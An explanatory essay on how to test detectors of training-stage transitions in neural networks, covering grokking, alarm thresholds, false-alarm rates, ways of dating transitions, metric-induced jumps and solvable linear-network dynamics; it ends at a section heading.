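# Testing training-stage detectors on neural networks whose transitions are understood

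## Training stages, detectors and the need for known cases

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. At each training step, the network processes a small batch of examples, and an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error in the outputs. A training run is the whole sequence of steps from random starting weights to the finished network. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step, which lets researchers later examine the network as it was at that point in training.

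Two curves summarise most runs. The loss curve plots the loss, which is the error that training reduces, against the step number. The test-accuracy curve plots the share of correct answers on examples left out of the training set. The two curves can improve at very different times, as in grokking, where a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. The training loss drops early, but test accuracy stays near chance, sometimes for thousands of steps, before climbing steeply.

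A transition is a change in what a network computes that happens within a short part of the training run. Many methods are meant to detect transitions, and they appeal in practice because they could give early warning. If an ability can appear within a brief stretch of training, a safety test on an earlier checkpoint gives little assurance about the final network. It is hard to check whether the methods work, because in most runs nobody knows when the transitions happened.

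An ability can appear quickly even though training changes the weights only a little at a time. One reason is that some abilities need several parts that are of little use separately. Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and copies what followed it. It usually relies on another head, one layer earlier, that records which token came before each token. Until both heads exist, neither lowers the loss much. Training can also stay near a saddle point, where the loss surface is almost level, for a long time and then leave it quickly. In grokking, a general solution grows slowly alongside a memorised one, and test accuracy jumps only once the general solution dominates.

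Some sudden jumps in a network's performance come from how it is scored. Suppose a task counts as solved only if ten tokens in a row are right. A network with an independent 80% chance of getting each token right solves the task 11% of the time, and one with a 95% chance solves it 60% of the time, though the per-token probability may have risen gradually. Scoring doesn't explain every reported jump, since researchers also see sharp changes in continuous measures and in internal structure.

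### A statistic and a decision rule

A detector has two parts, a statistic and a decision rule. The statistic is a number computed from the run at regular intervals. The decision rule turns the resulting series into an alarm or a stage boundary, the step at which one stage ends and the next begins. Researchers tend to focus on the statistic, but the rule matters just as much, because different rules can give very different alarm times for the same series.

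A simple rule compares the statistic with its own early values. The alarm fires at the first step where the statistic exceeds m × b, where b is the median of the first few measurements (the baseline window) and m is a chosen multiple. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, uses m = 10 and a baseline window of three measurements, and also requires the statistic to exceed a fixed floor of 20 so that small fluctuations above a near-zero baseline don't trigger the alarm. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, also set the threshold at ten times a baseline taken from the run itself, but require two consecutive windows to exceed it so that a single spike does not count. For routine monitoring, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) proposes measuring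 every 100 to 500 steps and raising an alarm when the statistic shows a sustained rise above ten times its baseline.

Statistics come in five main families.

- Behavioural statistics use only the network's outputs, such as its accuracy on one skill or, in the detector of Wang and colleagues, the distribution of the log-probabilities it gives to correct answers.
- Weight statistics describe the weights themselves, for example the effective rank of a weight matrix (roughly, how many independent directions it uses), which *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) follows through training.
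- Gradient and curvature statistics probe the slope and bend of the loss surface around the current weights, as Xu does by taking two gradient steps in both orders and measuring how far apart the results land.
- Representation statistics summarise the internal signals that inputs produce inside the network, for example by estimating how evenly those signals spread over the available directions.
- Degeneracy statistics, chiefly the local learning coefficient (LLC), measure how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current weights, with lower values where more directions leave the loss nearly unchanged.

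### Why an ordinary run cannot test a detector

Suppose a detector fires at step 40,000 of a language model's training. An analyst who checks the alarm by looking for something that changed around that step will nearly always find it.

One reason is that curves with memory bend of their own accord. Climate researchers met this problem when they searched temperature records for "regime shifts". Rodionov (2006), in *Use of prewhitening in climate regime shift detection*, simulated series in which each value keeps a fraction ρ of the previous value's distance from the mean and adds fresh noise:

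X(t) − μ = ρ (X(t−1) − μ) + noise

The mean μ is constant, so any shift a test reports is a false alarm. Rodionov ran a test designed to give false alarms 10% of the time on 1,000 such series of 100 points each. At ρ = 0.8, it reported a shift in almost half of them. Successive points on a training curve are also strongly correlated, since each checkpoint starts from the weights of the previous one. One can subtract the part of each value carried over from the previous point before testing, but this makes real shifts harder to detect. In Rodionov's simulations, detection of a real shift of two standard deviations fell from 90% of series at ρ = 0 to 25% at ρ = 0.6.

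Plots of the weights can mislead in a similar way. Researchers often plot a training run using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which the weights vary most. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what this plot looks like for a pure random walk. In the limit of many steps and far more dimensions than steps, the first component carries about 60% of the variance, and the k-th component at step t of an n-step walk follows cos(πkt/n). Plotting the second component against the first therefore gives a smooth arc that turns round at t = n/2, even though nothing about the walk changes there. If the same walk is stopped at step n/2, the turn appears at n/4 instead.

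When a detector raises an alarm and someone then looks for an explanation of the mechanism, finding a convincing one is only weak evidence that the alarm was right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that several standard methods for explaining networks give plausible explanations even of randomly initialised ones.

Some studies avoid the problem by defining the event as whatever the detector flags. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts a "phase transition" in an image classifier whenever the separation between classes passes a threshold from one epoch (a fixed block of training) to the next. On two standard image collections, the count has a strong negative correlation with final test accuracy, so it may well be a useful measure of training quality. But it can't be evidence that the threshold finds real transitions,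 because any count would be correct under this definition.

Most early-warning evidence is also retrospective. Researchers analyse a mechanism after it has formed, choose a statistic that tracks it, and compute that statistic on saved checkpoints. This is a reasonable way to find candidate detectors, but testing them requires a reference time, which is the training step at which the transition happened according to evidence independent of the detector.

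*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) shows how much difference it can make to have an independent check on what a network has learned. Kakati trained image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of features, on synthetic images built from three known factors, without using labels. At every checkpoint, a simple readout measured how well those factors could be recovered from the features. In nine of ten default runs, this measure rose, then fell abruptly and stayed down. Meanwhile, the loss kept falling, and most of the eleven label-free signals Kakati tracked kept improving. On natural photographs, where nobody knows what an encoder should retain at each checkpoint, the same signals would have looked like evidence that training was going well.

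Kakati then tried three standard alarm methods on every signal. The best pairings of signal and method, picked with hindsight, fired within ten epochs of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines. This doesn't prove that the signals contain no trace of the decline, since other methods or thresholds might do better. People who build testbeds also risk using information that a real training run doesn't supply. One signal, computed wrongly at first, flagged most declines on time, but it relied on knowing which factor was which.

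### Scoring alarms

Four invented runs of 6,000 steps each are enough to define the scores. The detector fires when its statistic exceeds ten times the baseline. Runs A and B go through the transition. Runs C and D are negative controls, made as similar as possible to the test runs but without the transition.

| Run | Baseline | Alarm line | Alarm time | Reference time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
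| A | 0.4 | 4 | 2,600 | 3,000 | +400 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 | 1,200 | 5,000 | +3,800 |
| C | 0.3 | 3 | 1,400 | no transition | undefined |
| D | 0.6 | 6 | no alarm | no transition | undefined |

Lead time is the reference time minus the alarm time, so it is positive when the detector fires first. Tolerance is the largest gap between the two times that still counts as a match. With a tolerance of 500 steps, run A is a hit. Run B is a miss because its alarm came 3,800 steps early, too early to locate the transition, and it would also be a miss if the detector had not fired. Run C is a false alarm, and in run D the detector correctly does not fire. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the transition in which the detector fires, which here is one in two.

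These scores depend on the tolerance. If it is cut to 300 steps, run A also becomes a miss. If it is removed, run B becomes a hit with the longest lead time in the table, and the average lead rises from 400 steps to 2,100. But the alarms in B and C both came around step 1,300, and the simplest reading is that this statistic tends to cross its threshold at about that point whether or not a transition is coming.

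A lead time means little without a false-alarm rate. A detector that fires at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead time but is useless. The average lead time doesn't reflect its false alarms, because runs without a transition have no lead time to include. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), a study of alarms for harmful behaviour that emerges while developers adapt a language model, handles this properly by leaving runs that never became dangerous out of the lead-time figures and counting their alarms separately as false positives.

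Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but can shorten the warning and miss some transitions. Wang and colleagues tested their detector on 5 runs that grokked, with onset defined as 99% test accuracy, and 12 that did not. When the detector required a single crossing of five times the baseline, it caught all 5 with a median lead of 1,774 steps, but it also fired in 11 of the other 12. When it required ten times the baseline in two consecutive windows, it caught 4 with a median lead of 1,068 steps and fired falsely in 6. Ecologists have found a similar trade-off in collapsing populations. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a threshold of one standard deviation gave warnings up to 16 days ahead with more than 50% false positives, while two standard deviations reduced false positives to about 10%.

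A receiver-operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. If the statistic has the same distribution in both kinds of run, the curve is a straight diagonal, as *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) explains, and the detector does no better than chance at any threshold.

These tests depend on negative controls, and many studies have few or none. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes how selecting only records that ended in a known transition biases the results, because fluctuations that happened to be large beforehand then look like warnings. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show early-warning signals although they have no critical transition.

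In Xu's main experiment, the alarm came before grokking onset, defined as 90% test accuracy, in all 12 runs that grokked. A sign test indicates that this order is very unlikely to be due to chance, but an alarm set to go off at step 500 in every run would have passed the same test. Two arithmetic tasks that the networks never learned to generalise are more informative, because the statistic still rose to 30 to 50 times its baseline on them, far past the tenfold threshold. Xu therefore calls the rise necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

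Controls also have to resemble the test runs closely. If every run that groks has strong weight decay (a pressure towards small weights) and every control has none, a detector can score perfectly just by detecting weight decay. But even closely matched runs can differ enough to trigger false alarms. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) set thresholds of 12 to 20 standard deviations for a representation statistic, and the alarm still fired on the held-out healthy run in all three rounds of testing. Healthy runs with different random seeds differed from each other by more than the noise within any one run. Taking the baseline from the run being tested removes this offset between seeds, but not a drift that healthy runs share.

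Negative results also need checking, because a detector that finds nothing may have been unable to detect anything. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) added an artificial signal of known strength to its data and reran the whole analysis. The test became reliable only when the added signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the signal in the real measurements, so the paper's negative result is evidence only against effects of at least that size.

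### What each testbed offers

Among the available testbeds, those with more certain reference times generally resemble real training less. Solved models are simple enough for researchers to derive the timing of a transition mathematically. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic show grokking, their final mechanism is understood, and repeat runs and controls take little compute. Sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few hidden bits of a long input, tests whether a detector can detect progress while the loss curve is flat. In in-context linear regression, the experimenter can move a network between two known ways of solving a problem by changing the number of training tasks. Networks trained on synthetic data can form induction heads, a mechanism that also forms in language models. Dated changes in language-model pretraining occur at a realistic scale, but the dates are less precise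 and there are hardly any controls. Planted skills are synthetic abilities or facts that the experimenter inserts into the training data at a known step and rate. They allow a comparison with a twin run without the insertion, although the network may not learn from the data at the step when it arrives.

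## What counts as knowing when a transition happened

Every lead time, hit and miss depends on a reference time, which can itself be wrong. Evidence for a reference time can come from four sources, listed here from strongest to weakest: a calculation from a solved model, a progress measure that tracks the growth of a reverse-engineered mechanism, an intervention that moves or prevents the transition, and a threshold on behaviour. Thresholds are by far the easiest to apply, which is probably why most grokking studies use one.

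### Four grounds for a reference time

In a solved model, a formula gives the loss at every moment of training, so no one has to judge from a curve when a transition happened. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) derives the delay between training accuracy and test accuracy reaching about 95% in a linear model. The formula is an approximation for late training and small error tolerances, and the calculated time is less reliable outside that range. A bigger problem is that the time can be correct without marking a transition. Late in training, this model's test loss is a fixed multiple k of its training loss, and both shrink at nearly the same exponential rate r, so test accuracy passes 95% roughly ln(k)/r after training accuracy does. This delay can be very long, but the model computes its answers in the same way before and after it. Some solved models give a distribution of times instead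 of a single one, because the time depends on the random starting weights, as in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022).

Most networks have no such formula, but researchers have worked out how a few of them compute their answers. They can follow that computation through the saved checkpoints with a progress measure, a quantity that tracks a mechanism as it forms. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* for a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 (sums wrap round to zero at 113). In their main run, the general mechanism formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 while the test loss stayed flat, and the loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. Correct dates for the mechanism and the behaviour can therefore be thousands of epochs apart.

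Progress measures of this kind use details of the finished network, which is acceptable for setting a reference time but not for an alarm. They may also miss an earlier version of the same mechanism. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, point out that an algorithm can persist while the components that carry it change. A measure can also track part of the right mechanism without being specific to the transition. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* tested a score for how closely a network's weights resemble the single waves of the known solution to modular addition. The score rose before grokking onset in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that never grokked.

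Barez and colleagues describe an experiment from 2022 in which researchers altered transformers so that a single layer could supply both halves of an induction head. One-layer networks then learned to make better predictions from earlier text, which they otherwise never do, and deeper networks went through the transition earlier than usual. This intervention is good evidence that the mechanism causes the improvement, but it doesn't by itself date the transition in an unaltered run.

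Interventions can also change more than researchers intend. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* tested whether capping the number of directions a weight matrix can use would speed up grokking. The usual way to impose such a cap is to write the matrix as a product of two thinner ones. In a small network without attention, grokking began at step 12,483 with the original matrix, at step 2,450 with the product form capped at 64 directions, and at step 1,667 with the product form and no cap. The product form therefore caused the speed-up, and the cap slowed grokking down.

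A threshold on behaviour can be used without a theory of the network, and it often dates the change users care about. Its main weakness is that the network may later fall back below the threshold. Hampton, Khan and Khan (*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, 2026) checked test accuracy every 200 epochs and dated grokking at the first check above 95%. All 25 of their standard two-layer networks passed 95%, but 22 later fell back to 95% or below at least once. A modified design passed it much sooner, at epoch 1,608 on average against 18,368, and relapsed in only 7 of 25 runs. Yet at epoch 50,000, 20 of the modified networks were above 95%, compared with 23 of the standard ones. Hampton and colleagues chose the relapse analysis after seeing how the runs ended, so it is exploratory, but it shows that which design is better depends on the date or state used to compare them.

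### Start, midpoint and end

Even a clean rise in accuracy takes time. A logistic curve is a convenient model of it:

a(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − t₀)/s))

Here a is test accuracy, t₀ is the midpoint of the rise, and s determines how long the rise takes. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln 9 × s, or about 4.39s. If that rise lasts 2,000 steps, s is about 455 and the usual landmarks are as follows.

| Test accuracy | Steps from the midpoint |
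|---|---|
| 10% | −1,000 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | +1,000 |
| 95% | +1,340 |
| 98% | +1,770 |
| 99% | +2,090 |

Published definitions of grokking onset span the lower half of this table. Xu's main experiment used 90%. Hampton and colleagues and *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* use 95%, while Wang and colleagues and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) use 99%. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* requires 98% at three consecutive evaluations, because accuracy can cross the threshold repeatedly at high learning rates. If onset is dated to the last of those evaluations instead of the first, it falls two evaluation intervals later.

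The 95% and 99% crossings lie about 750 steps apart, which is of the same order as some reported lead times. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* gives lead times of 600 to 1,600 steps for Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic. An alarm 1,500 steps after the midpoint would be 160 steps late under the 95% definition and 590 steps early under the 99% definition. Two detectors from different papers can't be ranked by lead time until someone dates the transitions in their runs in the same way.

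*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative threshold, the point where a network comes within 5% of its own maximum test accuracy. This allows comparisons with tasks on which accuracy levels off at, say, 80% and never reaches a fixed threshold. However, researchers can't date the transition until the run is over.

The start and end of a transition are harder to date. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) puts the start of generalisation at the first step with validation accuracy above 0% and the end at the first step with 100%. An untrained network guessing among 97 answers gets about one in a hundred right, so with thousands of test questions the start could come almost immediately. The end also depends on the size of the test set. On the logistic curve, the expected number of errors falls to one about 3,140 steps after the midpoint with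 1,000 questions, and about 4,190 steps after it with 10,000.

Dating a transition late makes detectors look better than they are. In the transformers of *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, average test accuracy was 16% at 3,000 steps before the 95% onset and 82% at 500 steps before it. A detector with a 500-step lead would have fired after most of the change in behaviour, while watching for 16% test accuracy would have given a lead of about 3,000 steps. It is safer to report the start, midpoint and end of the transition, and where each alarm falls among them.

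Definitions also determine which runs serve as controls. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) describes grokking as a matter of degree, with runs being more grokking-like when the delay is longer and the jump more abrupt. Any study that counts false alarms must therefore choose a cutoff. In Wang and colleagues' study, one group of runs reached 99% test accuracy at step 3,398 on average, and another group, with stronger weight decay, reached it by step 1,528. After seeing the data, they set the cutoff between grokking and early generalisation in the gap between the groups, which looks reasonable because the gap is wide. But if early generalisers count as runs without the transition, an alarm before their rise in accuracy counts as a false alarm, even though these networks did learn to generalise.

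### Jumps that come from the metric

The ten-token task described earlier shows how scoring can turn gradual progress into a jump. The best-known version of this argument comes from a debate about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that were absent in small language models and present in large ones, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring often produces the jump. If a network gets each token right with probability p, and a task requires L correct tokens in a row, then

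accuracy ≈ p^L

The formula treats the errors as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they aren't, but the curves it gives resemble the published ones. With L = 10, raising p from 0.80 to 0.99 raises exact match from 11% to 90%. Longer answers give a steeper curve. With L = 50, exact match is below 8% at p = 0.95 and about 60% at p = 0.99.

The same arithmetic applies over training time, where it changes when a transition appears to happen as well as how sharp it looks. Suppose p rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.99 over 1,900 steps. It is halfway through its rise at step 950, but ten-token exact match doesn't reach its own halfway point until after step 1,300. A small test set adds to the problem, because a network that succeeds once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on 100 questions.

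Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 family of language models. When they scored the same outputs in two ways, a score that counted wrong tokens improved smoothly with model size, whereas exact match jumped. Larger test sets also showed that the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both of which give full credit or none. That share would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those metrics anyway, so the comparison on the same outputs is the stronger evidence.

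Later work found jumps that this argument doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer and a squared-error score. Performance still began to improve only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that changing the metric also doesn't remove the jumps on some tasks, including modular arithmetic. Barez and colleagues add that abrupt changes appear within single training runs, in the losses on individual examples and in internal representations.

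Internal measurements are the most direct reply, provided they don't depend on accuracy. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* counted how many directions of each weight matrix a transformer needs to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. Over the 3,000 steps before onset, the count fell from 27–53 per matrix to 11–17, and no scoring threshold produced that fall. In a simpler network trained with squared error, though, two ways of counting gave different results. The number of directions needed to keep 99% of test accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 after onset, while the number needed to keep the outputs within 10% stayed near 122. The apparent transition in the first count came from its use of accuracy. The correct answers had pulled further ahead of the wrong ones, so the network could lose more directions before any prediction changed.

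Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually while their combined effect rises sharply. The jump in the total is real, but it doesn't match a jump in any single head. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump survives a change of metric, data subset and prompt, and whether a mechanism supports it. For a reference time, the easiest of these checks is to plot a continuous score at the same checkpoints as accuracy.

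### Circular reference times

Validation is circular when the reference time comes from the signal being tested. If a researcher dates the transition at the step where a weight matrix loses rank fastest, then tests a detector that looks for rapid loss of rank, the detected time will closely match the reference time on every run, including runs that contain only noise.

Sometimes a detector and the reference time it is tested against are partly calculated from the same model outputs. For example, the detector might track the probability of the correct answer on the test questions, while the reference time comes from accuracy on the same questions. The correct answer's probability has to rise relative to the other answers' before it becomes the highest, so some of the detector's lead time follows from how the two measures are defined. The detector may still be useful in practice, but its lead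 isn't independent evidence that it tracks a mechanism.

Tuning can have the same effect. When *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* applied a three-standard-deviation alarm to the wave score in its simpler network, the alarm fired at the end of whatever baseline window the researchers chose, so anyone who knew the onset could have picked a window that gave an impressive lead. Researchers have similar freedom when they match alarms to events afterwards. According to Barez and colleagues, most evidence for the LLC comes from matching of this kind, and nobody has yet shown that the LLC predicts a transition in advance.

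Testing a measure on new runs guards against fitting it to the runs used to define it. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* defined its measure of rank loss on 15 random seeds and then trained networks on 15 more. On average, the steepest loss of rank came 964 steps after onset in the original runs and 850 steps after onset in the new ones. The paper dated onset from test accuracy and rank loss from the weights, so neither date was derived from the other.

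### Phase transitions and rapid smooth change

Many papers use "phase transition" for abrupt changes in training, but the term has a stricter meaning in physics. The standard example is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Below a critical temperature most of them line up, and above it they are disordered. Manning-Coe and colleagues trained networks to tell the two phases apart on 16 × 16 grids. This is harder than it sounds because the overall magnetisation determines the phase only in an infinite grid at equilibrium. In any finite grid, average quantities such as the energy vary smoothly with temperature, so an exact critical point exists only in the limit of infinite size.

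In a toy system, N parts all share one of two states, and each part adds x to the log-odds of the second state. The probability of the second state is then 1 / (1 + exp(−Nx)), the same logistic shape as before. It rises from 10% to 90% over a range of 4.39/N in x, which is 0.044 for 100 parts and 0.00044 for 10,000. The curve is smooth at every finite size, but it approaches a step as N grows.

Evidence for a phase transition in the physicist's sense would have to come from networks of increasing size, with the rise taking up an ever smaller part of the training run. A steep curve from a single network can't provide it. Barez and colleagues use the term loosely, for any qualitative shift in behaviour or representations, without assuming a discontinuity. This is enough for testing detectors, but it means that a finite network has no exact instant of transition that better measurement could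 find. The tolerance used to score a detector should therefore be at least as wide as the transition.

### Transitions across a setting

The Ising model's transition also happens as a setting, temperature, changes rather than over time. Machine-learning papers use the same name for transitions across a setting and transitions during training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) defines a "grokking point" as the smallest network size at which generalisation lags behind memorisation in all ten random seeds. The task-diversity threshold is likewise a number of pretraining tasks, not a training step.

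A detector of the sort described so far can't be early or late for such a threshold, because each value of the setting needs its own training run and no network crosses the threshold. When a transition happens during training, a single network goes through it, and an alarm can come first. The estimated threshold needs to be tested with new seeds, more closely spaced values and longer training to see whether it changes.

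Longer training matters because a transition that is only delayed can look absent if the run stops too early. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, the delay before generalisation grows without limit as a setting called λ approaches 1. Each halving of the distance to 1 makes the delay more than four times as long. If every run stops at the same step, grokking will seem to disappear at some value short of 1, and training for longer will move that value closer to 1. Similarly, only 8 of Hampton and colleagues' 25 standard one-layer networks crossed 95% by epoch 50,000. They did so at epoch 37,350 on average, so stopping at epoch 30,000 would probably have missed most of them. The other 17 may never grok or may not have grokked yet, which makes them doubtful negative controls.

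## Transitions whose timing can be calculated

When a model's training dynamics have been solved, we can calculate whether a missing transition would have appeared with longer training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these dynamics for a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. A 2026 account of grokking still builds on the same family of networks.

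### The two-layer linear network

A linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another, so it can only compute what a single matrix could. Its training is still nonlinear, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other.

Saxe and colleagues split the task into modes, using a singular value decomposition of the correlations between inputs and outputs. Each mode pairs one pattern in the inputs with one pattern in the outputs, and its size s measures how strongly the two go together. Let p be the strength of a mode in the first layer and q its strength in the second. Gradient descent then gives

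τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where t counts training steps and τ is one divided by the learning rate. Each layer grows at a rate proportional to the other's strength, so when both are near zero neither grows much, and the network sits on a plateau. The network's overall strength in the mode is a = pq. If the layers start equal, the two equations combine into one:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

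The time to go from a starting strength a₀ to a strength a is therefore

t = (τ/2s) × ln[ a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a)) ]

This is a logistic curve, the shape used earlier as a model of rising accuracy, except that here it follows from the training equations.

The formula is exact only under several assumptions. Training minimises squared error on the whole dataset at once, in steps small enough to treat as continuous, a limit known as gradient flow. The inputs are whitened, so their features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The modes use separate directions in the hidden layer, so they don't compete, and each mode starts with equal strength in both layers. Saxe and colleagues also solved the case of unequal layers, in which p² − q² stays constant during training. With small starting weights, the learning time is still roughly proportional to τ/s.

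Small random starting weights break the assumption about separate directions. To see how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues ran 100 simulations from random weights and compared when each mode was half learned with the predicted time. Competition between modes delayed learning somewhat, but the formula remained a reasonable approximation. It also roughly fitted a network with a nonlinear hidden layer on the same task, though they warn that the fit probably depends on the task.

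### Calibrating a detector

Take two modes, s = 3 and s = 1, that both start at a strength of 0.001. The formula gives these times:

| Event | s = 3 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength reaches ten times its starting value | 0.38τ | 1.16τ |
| 10% of final strength | 0.97τ | 2.35τ |
| Loss falls fastest | 1.22τ | 3.11τ |
| 50% of final strength | 1.33τ | 3.45τ |
| 90% of final strength | 1.70τ | 4.55τ |

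At a learning rate of 0.001, τ is 1,000 steps, so the modes reach half-height at about steps 1,330 and 3,450. The rise from 10% to 90% takes τ ln(81)/(2s), which is about 730 steps for the stronger mode and 2,200 for the weaker one.

Calibration starts with the detector's delay. If a detector averages the last 0.5τ of mode-strength measurements and looks for half-height, the average reaches half-height exactly 0.25τ late for both modes, because the curve is symmetric about its midpoint. An analyst can subtract this delay. Infrequent checkpoints, however, lose timing information that no correction can recover. With one checkpoint every τ steps, the stronger mode is at 12% of its final strength at the first checkpoint and 98% at the second, so nearly the whole transition falls between them.

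Bias is harder to remove because no single correction fits both modes. The loss is half the sum of (s − a)² over the modes, and each mode lowers it fastest when a = s/3. A detector that marks the steepest fall in the loss will therefore mark each transition before half-height, by 0.12τ for the stronger mode and 0.35τ for the weaker one.

In theory, the earlier tenfold alarm rule would give advance warning here. Applied to the mode strength, it fires 0.95τ before half-height for the stronger mode and 2.30τ before half-height for the weaker one. But if both modes start at 0.0001, the lead times grow to 1.33τ and 3.45τ, even though the detector is the same and the rises are just as steep. Much of a lead time can therefore come from how small the starting weights were. Even with the original starting strength, the stronger mode has reached only 0.3% of its final strength when the alarm fires.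 That is easy to measure on a noise-free curve but might be impossible to measure on a real one.

The same pair of modes can test whether a detector separates two stages. The stronger mode reaches 90% of its final strength 0.65τ before the weaker one reaches 10%, so the stages hardly overlap. But the loss's maximum rate of decrease is proportional to s³, so it is 27 times smaller for the weaker mode. A slope threshold chosen for the first transition could easily miss the second.

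If the weaker mode is raised to s = 2, it reaches half-height earlier, at 1.90τ, only 0.57τ after the other mode. The two mode strengths still rise separately, but the slope of the loss now has a single peak, so a detector that counts peaks would report one transition instead of two. By gradually raising the weaker mode from s = 1 towards s = 3, an experimenter can find the smallest gap at which a given detector still separates the two transitions.

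Depth makes the rises more abrupt. For the two-layer network with s = 1, the rise from 10% to 90% lasts 64% as long as the wait for half-height. Saxe and colleagues also solved the limit of infinitely many layers, where the rise from the same starting strength lasts only 1.3% as long as the wait. Reducing the starting strength tenfold makes the wait about ten times longer in this limit, but adds only a fixed amount in the two-layer network. Deep linear networks are therefore a harder test of early warning, because the plateau is long and there is very little time to detect its end.

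### Escape driven by noise

All these times follow from the starting weights, so two runs with the same starting weights make the transition at the same step. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) describe transitions whose timing does not follow from the starting weights alone. They study linear networks trained with L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared weights, and attribute the delay in grokking to a trap that the network leaves only by chance.

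The trap comes from how the penalty depends on depth. In a network with L layers of weights, the smallest penalty for giving a mode strength a is proportional to a^(2/L). With three layers the exponent is 2/3, so the penalty rises infinitely steeply from zero, while the fit to the data improves only in proportion to a. A small step away from zero therefore always makes the total loss worse, even where a large step would improve it. The network can stay at zero in a metastable state, which is stable against small disturbances but not large ones. With two layers the penalty is proportional to a and this barrier disappears, so adding the penalty to the two-layer network of Saxe and colleagues would not create a trap.

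Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and the resulting noise sometimes pushes the network over the barrier. The noise is stronger with a higher learning rate η or a smaller batch size B. Ersoy and Wiesner borrow a law from the physics of chemical reactions for the mean escape time T:

ln T = ln T₀ + k × B/η

Here k is proportional to the effective height of the barrier, and T₀ sets the timescale. Escape times are therefore very sensitive to the training settings. If k × B/η is 3, halving the learning rate doubles it to 6 and makes the mean escape time about 20 times longer for the same T₀.

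Ersoy and Wiesner tested this on a three-layer network with two modes, of sizes 0.9 and 0.8. From random weights, the network learned both modes in about 10 epochs. When they started it from a checkpoint where training under a stronger penalty had suppressed the weaker mode, that mode stayed suppressed for about 5,500 epochs and then appeared abruptly. When both modes started suppressed, learning took more than 10,000 epochs. In another experiment, with only 25 training examples, the test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply, as in grokking.

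The escape law fitted well across five learning rates with 50 seeds each (R² = 0.991). But the batch size was 64 throughout, so the predicted dependence on batch size remains untested. A lower learning rate also makes every other part of training take more steps, so some of the increase in escape time would occur even without a barrier. Varying the batch size instead, and measuring time in steps rather than epochs, would avoid this problem.

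The calculated barrier is less reliable than the measured times. The paper puts the top of the barrier at a mode strength of 0.41, but its own equation gives about 0.09. By the same equation, the trapped state has slightly lower regularised loss than the fully learned state at the penalty used, which fits poorly with an account in which the network escapes to a better solution.

Ordinary grokking may not work this way. The long delays appeared because the experimenters put the network in the trap, whereas grokking runs normally start from random weights. The linear model in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* groks without any weight penalty and under full-batch training, which has no batch noise. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes another solvable model that needs no regularization. Noise-driven escape therefore can't be the only cause of grokking, and Ersoy and Wiesner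 themselves suggest that the name may cover several mechanisms.

### When the right answer is a distribution

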